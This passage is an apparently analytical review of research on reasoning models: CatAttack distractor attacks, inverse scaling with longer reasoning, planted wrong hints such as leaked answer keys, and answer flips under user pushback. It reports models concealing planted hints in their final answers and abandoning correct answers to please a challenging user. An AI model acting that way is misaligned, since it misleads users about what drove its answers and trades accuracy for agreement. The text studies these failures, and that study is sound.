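Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for irrelevant text that would mislead a model on any mathematics problem. Their method, CatAttack, uses GPT-4o to repeatedly rewrite a problem until DeepSeek-V3, a cheaper model without a long reasoning trace, gets it wrong. It succeeded on 574 of the 1,618 problems that DeepSeek-V3 had solved, and 114 of the rewritten problems also misled DeepSeek-R1.

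The researchers then checked the rewritten problems that had misled R1. Only about 60% still had the same meaning, and in about 80% of those the model's answer was really wrong. From these they picked three additions that could go at the end of any problem:

- advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings
- the "interesting fact" that cats sleep for most of their lives
- a misleading question, such as whether the answer could be around 175

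In a test on 225 problems, R1's error rate rose from 1.5% without the additions to 4.5% with them. The error rate of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's traces rose from about 2.8% to 8.0%.

These increases are less impressive than they look. The higher figures count a problem as failed if any of the three additions led to a wrong answer, so the model had three chances to fail. If R1 had an independent 1.5% chance of error on each attempt, it would fail at least once in three attempts 4.4% of the time:

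1 − (1 − 0.015)³ ≈ 0.044

The same calculation for the Qwen model gives about 8.2%. The true baseline for three attempts is probably lower, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems, so its errors are not independent. Even so, Rajeev and colleagues compare the combined figure with the error rate for a single attempt, which exaggerates the effect.

The results for each addition are a better guide. The cat sentence left R1's error rate unchanged, although the abstract claims that it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. In the Qwen model, it multiplied the error rate by 1.24. The misleading question had the largest effect on R1. It doubled the error rate, but this is only three or four more wrong answers out of 225 problems. The question is also closer to a hint than to an irrelevant sentence.

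Even the example of that hint is doubtful, because the model's answer seems to have been wrong without the hint and right with it. In the problem, Jim and Bob weigh 200 pounds together, and Bob's weight minus three times Jim's is a quarter of Bob's. Bob therefore weighs four times as much as Jim, or 160 pounds. The paper lists the model's answer as 171.43 without the hint and 160 with it.

With the additions, R1's response was also more than twice its original length in 16% of cases, and o1's in 10%. Rajeev and colleagues don't report how often this happens when a model repeats the same unaltered problem, so some of this may be normal variation too.

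### When more reasoning does harm

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found stronger effects with very easy questions. A model might be told that it has an apple and an orange, then asked how many fruits it has, with one to five distractors in between, such as statements about probabilities or pieces of Python code. The correct answer is always 2. There were 2,500 questions with mathematical distractors and 2,500 with code.

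With reasoning off, Claude Opus 4 answered nearly all of the questions correctly. As it reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with mathematical distractors and to about 80% with code distractors. Its reasoning traces mention the simple answer and then return to the distractors, apparently to use all the information in the prompt. OpenAI's o3 was much more stable with mathematical distractors, and its accuracy with code distractors rose with reasoning effort.

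This comparison is useful because the questions and the model stay the same. But Gema and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning with a token budget and instructions such as "think harder". Such an instruction might itself affect the answer, because being told to think harder about an apple and an orange could reasonably suggest that the question is a trick.

They therefore ran another version that didn't mention a budget, sampling five responses to each question and ranking them by length. With five mathematical distractors, DeepSeek-R1 was right about 70% of the time in its shortest responses and 30% in its longest. Comparing responses to the same question removes differences in difficulty, but it doesn't show that length caused the errors. A model that has made a mistake for some other reason will probably also write more.

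*Lost in the Noise* (2026) used the same ranking method on other tasks. Without distractors, longer responses were more accurate on some benchmarks and less accurate on others. With misleading distractors, longer responses were less accurate for every model and benchmark tested.

Longer reasoning can also lead a model to rely more on a spurious feature. Gema and colleagues gave models facts about 500 students, such as their stress level and hours of sleep and study, and asked for each student's grade. Study time was by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the true grades. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on study time. With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini also got worse, but Qwen3-32B improved.

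Without example grades, a model cannot determine which features matter for these particular students. Sleep and stress are plausible guesses, so relying on them is poor judgment more than a learned shortcut. When the prompt included 8 or 16 students with their grades, all the models made better predictions, and Opus 4 continued to rely on study time however long it reasoned.

Most ordinary problems don't show this pattern. Accuracy stayed high as reasoning became longer on GSM8K and on a version of it with irrelevant sentences added. These experiments show that longer reasoning can make a model trained by reinforcement learning do worse on certain questions. But none of them includes a model from before that training, which might have the same problem if it wrote equally long traces.

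### A familiar puzzle with a different answer

Gema and colleagues noticed that models often misjudged a question's difficulty from the way it was framed. To test this, they wrote 812 trivial questions that look like famous puzzles. One imitates the birthday paradox, which usually asks how many people have to be in a room before two of them are more likely than not to share a birthday. For n people, the chance that at least two share one is

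P = 1 − (365 × 364 × … × (365 − n + 1)) / 365ⁿ

With 22 people it is 47.6% and with 23 it is 50.7%, so the usual answer is 23.

The altered birthday puzzle describes a room of n people in which the chance of a shared birthday is 50.7%, and ends with "Calculate how many rooms there are." The answer is 1, because the text mentions one room. A model that recognizes the puzzle and carries out the remembered calculation will answer 23, which is the number of people in the room.

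A memorized method still works when only the numbers in a question change, but it doesn't help with questions that merely resemble a known paradox. On these questions, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, and they often began their traces by naming the paradox.

The effect of distractors is the best evidence that the models got fake paradoxes wrong because they recognized a famous puzzle in them. Adding distractors lowered accuracy on the apple-and-orange questions but tended to raise it on the fake paradoxes, most clearly for o3. The extra text presumably made the famous puzzle harder to recognize, so the models attended more to the actual question.

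Some of the errors could come from a sensible guess about users rather than from a memorized pattern. Almost nobody who describes the birthday paradox wants to know the number of rooms, so a model might assume that the user has made a mistake and answer the question they probably meant. That would still be a failure to answer the text as written. Asking the model to state what it has been asked to find before it solves the problem would help to distinguish these explanations.

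Gema and colleagues suggest that current training may reward recognizing known problems over reasoning correctly. This is plausible, since most training problems that resemble the birthday paradox are versions of it. But without results from before reinforcement learning, a tendency to rely on recognition could equally come from pretraining.

### Hints that point to a wrong answer

Planting a hint in a question can test whether the hint changes a model's answer and whether the reasoning trace mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. Without hints, their accuracy ranged from 67.7% to 90.9%. Young then added six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong option for a given question, which gave 5,976 runs per kind of hint.

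A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the option it pointed to. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the trace acknowledged relying on it:

| Hint | Runs in which the model switched to the hinted option | Share of these whose trace acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Someone obtained the answer key without authorization | 3,232 (54%) | 79.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 (47%) | 77.7% |
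| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 (34%) | 53.9% |
| A tag in the prompt gives this as the answer | 1,531 (26%) | 69.9% |
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 (11%) | 35.5% |
| This answer is always option A | 186 (3%) | not assessed |

An explicit false hint easily misled these reasoning models, but the position of an option hardly affected them, which agrees with Ku's results. On average, MiniMax-M2.5 switched to the hinted option in 20.2% of runs and Qwen3.5-27B in 44.6%.

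Across the five written hints, 69.7% of the traces from influenced cases included an acknowledgement of the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model uses for each token was a poor predictor of this rate.

A model can choose the hinted option by chance, so some of the missing acknowledgments may not be omissions. The last row gives a rough upper limit of about 186 such cases per hint. If that many of the 650 cases with the "earlier conversation" hint were coincidences, the acknowledgment rate for the others would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. Excluding coincidences makes little difference for the more influential hints.

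The definition of an acknowledgment matters more. Young also used a method that first searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models. For the professor hint, this method found acknowledgments in 97.3% of traces, while Sonnet found them in 53.9%. A trace can mention the professor only while summarizing the prompt, as the loan traces did with nationality.

This helps to explain why reported acknowledgment rates for DeepSeek-R1 differ so much. Young reports 74.8%, but *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which introduced these six kinds of hint, reported 39% for R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. One of Young's hints told the model to use the leaked answer, which makes the hint easier to mention.

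People who see only the final answer are much less likely to see the hint mentioned. A simple keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%.

All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers. Young also describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Unlike a correct hint, a wrong one conflicts with the model's own work, which gives the model a discrepancy to mention. The model also may not have needed a correct hint if it could have solved the puzzle without it.

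*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention cues in their reasoning significantly more often than non-reasoning models, across different kinds of cue. According to Young, the 2025 study that introduced the hints also found that reinforcement learning with outcome rewards modestly increased how often models acknowledged them, but the gains then levelled off. Reasoning traces still leave out many hints, but these results give no reason to think that reinforcement learning made this worse. Cues planted during training are a different case, because the reward itself favoured relying on them.

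### Pushback from the user

A user can also mislead a model after it has answered. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked models a question and then challenged the answer eight times without offering new evidence. The challenges included "Are you sure?", an appeal to what most people think and a suggestion of a specific wrong answer.

In one case, Qwen3-32B correctly answered C to a question about where tonsillar tissue is found. After being asked "Are you sure?" once, it went through the options again in its trace and concluded that the answer was C, but gave D as its final answer.

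Li and colleagues measured how often this happened when a right answer first changed to a wrong one. A language model read each trace, without seeing the question or the right answer, and identified the option it supported. The last two columns below multiply their figures to show both kinds of change as a share of the answers that were right at first:

| Questions and mode | Right answers that later changed to wrong | Share of these with a trace that still supported the right answer | Changed, trace right | Changed, trace wrong or unclear |
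|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, reasoning on | 12.0% | 50.7% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| General knowledge, reasoning off | 30.1% | 12.8% | 3.9% | 26.2% |
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning on | 17.5% | 50.0% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning off | 37.1% | 14.6% | 5.4% | 31.7% |

Each set had 700 questions. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Qwen3-32B gave in less than half as often with reasoning on as with it off. But when it did give in with reasoning on, its trace still supported the right answer about half the time.

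Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates this gap between trace and answer. The last two columns suggest a more modest effect. Reasoning mainly prevented cases in which the written argument changed along with the answer. Cases in which the answer changed but the argument didn't became only slightly more common. Even if their number hadn't increased at all on the general-knowledge questions, their share of changed answers would still have risen from 12.8% to about 32%, because the total number of changed answers fell so much. With reasoning off, there is also no separate trace for the answer to contradict.

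Results from other models fit this. GPT-OSS-20B writes its reasoning in a separate channel, and its trace supported the right answer in 9 of its 17 changes on MMLU-Pro. Li and colleagues ran Gemma 4 31B without its thinking mode and asked it to reason within its reply. Its trace supported the right answer in only 2 of 9 changes. These samples are very small.

The classification seems sound. When GPT-4o reread 100 of the traces that seemed to support the right answer, it picked the same option in 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and picked a different option in one.

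Li and colleagues also examined the probabilities Qwen3-32B gave to each option immediately after its trace. In 80 of the cases where the trace was correct but the answer was wrong, the correct option was the most likely one 84% of the time, with an average probability of 0.82. They conclude that something overrides the correct answer as the model writes its reply. Their finding that the problem was concentrated in rounds where the user suggested a specific wrong answer supports this. Chance may also play a part, because a model that samples its answers will sometimes choose an option with a probability of 0.18, and looking only at wrong answers selects for those cases.

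A correct trace followed by a wrong answer is the reverse of the usual concern, which is that a model reaches its answer without using its reasoning. The gap between trace and answer was smaller in mathematics, where the answer is usually the result of the last step. On GSM8K, only 4.3% of right answers (25 cases) changed under pressure, and in 8 of these the trace still supported the right answer.

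Li and colleagues tried to fix the mismatch by detecting it and having the model answer again in line with its trace. On the general-knowledge questions, this method corrected the answer in 13% of the cases where it intervened and did harm in 56%, which lowered final accuracy by 2.6 points. They propose that the traces also contained the user's wrong suggestion, and that the model often adopted it when it answered again.
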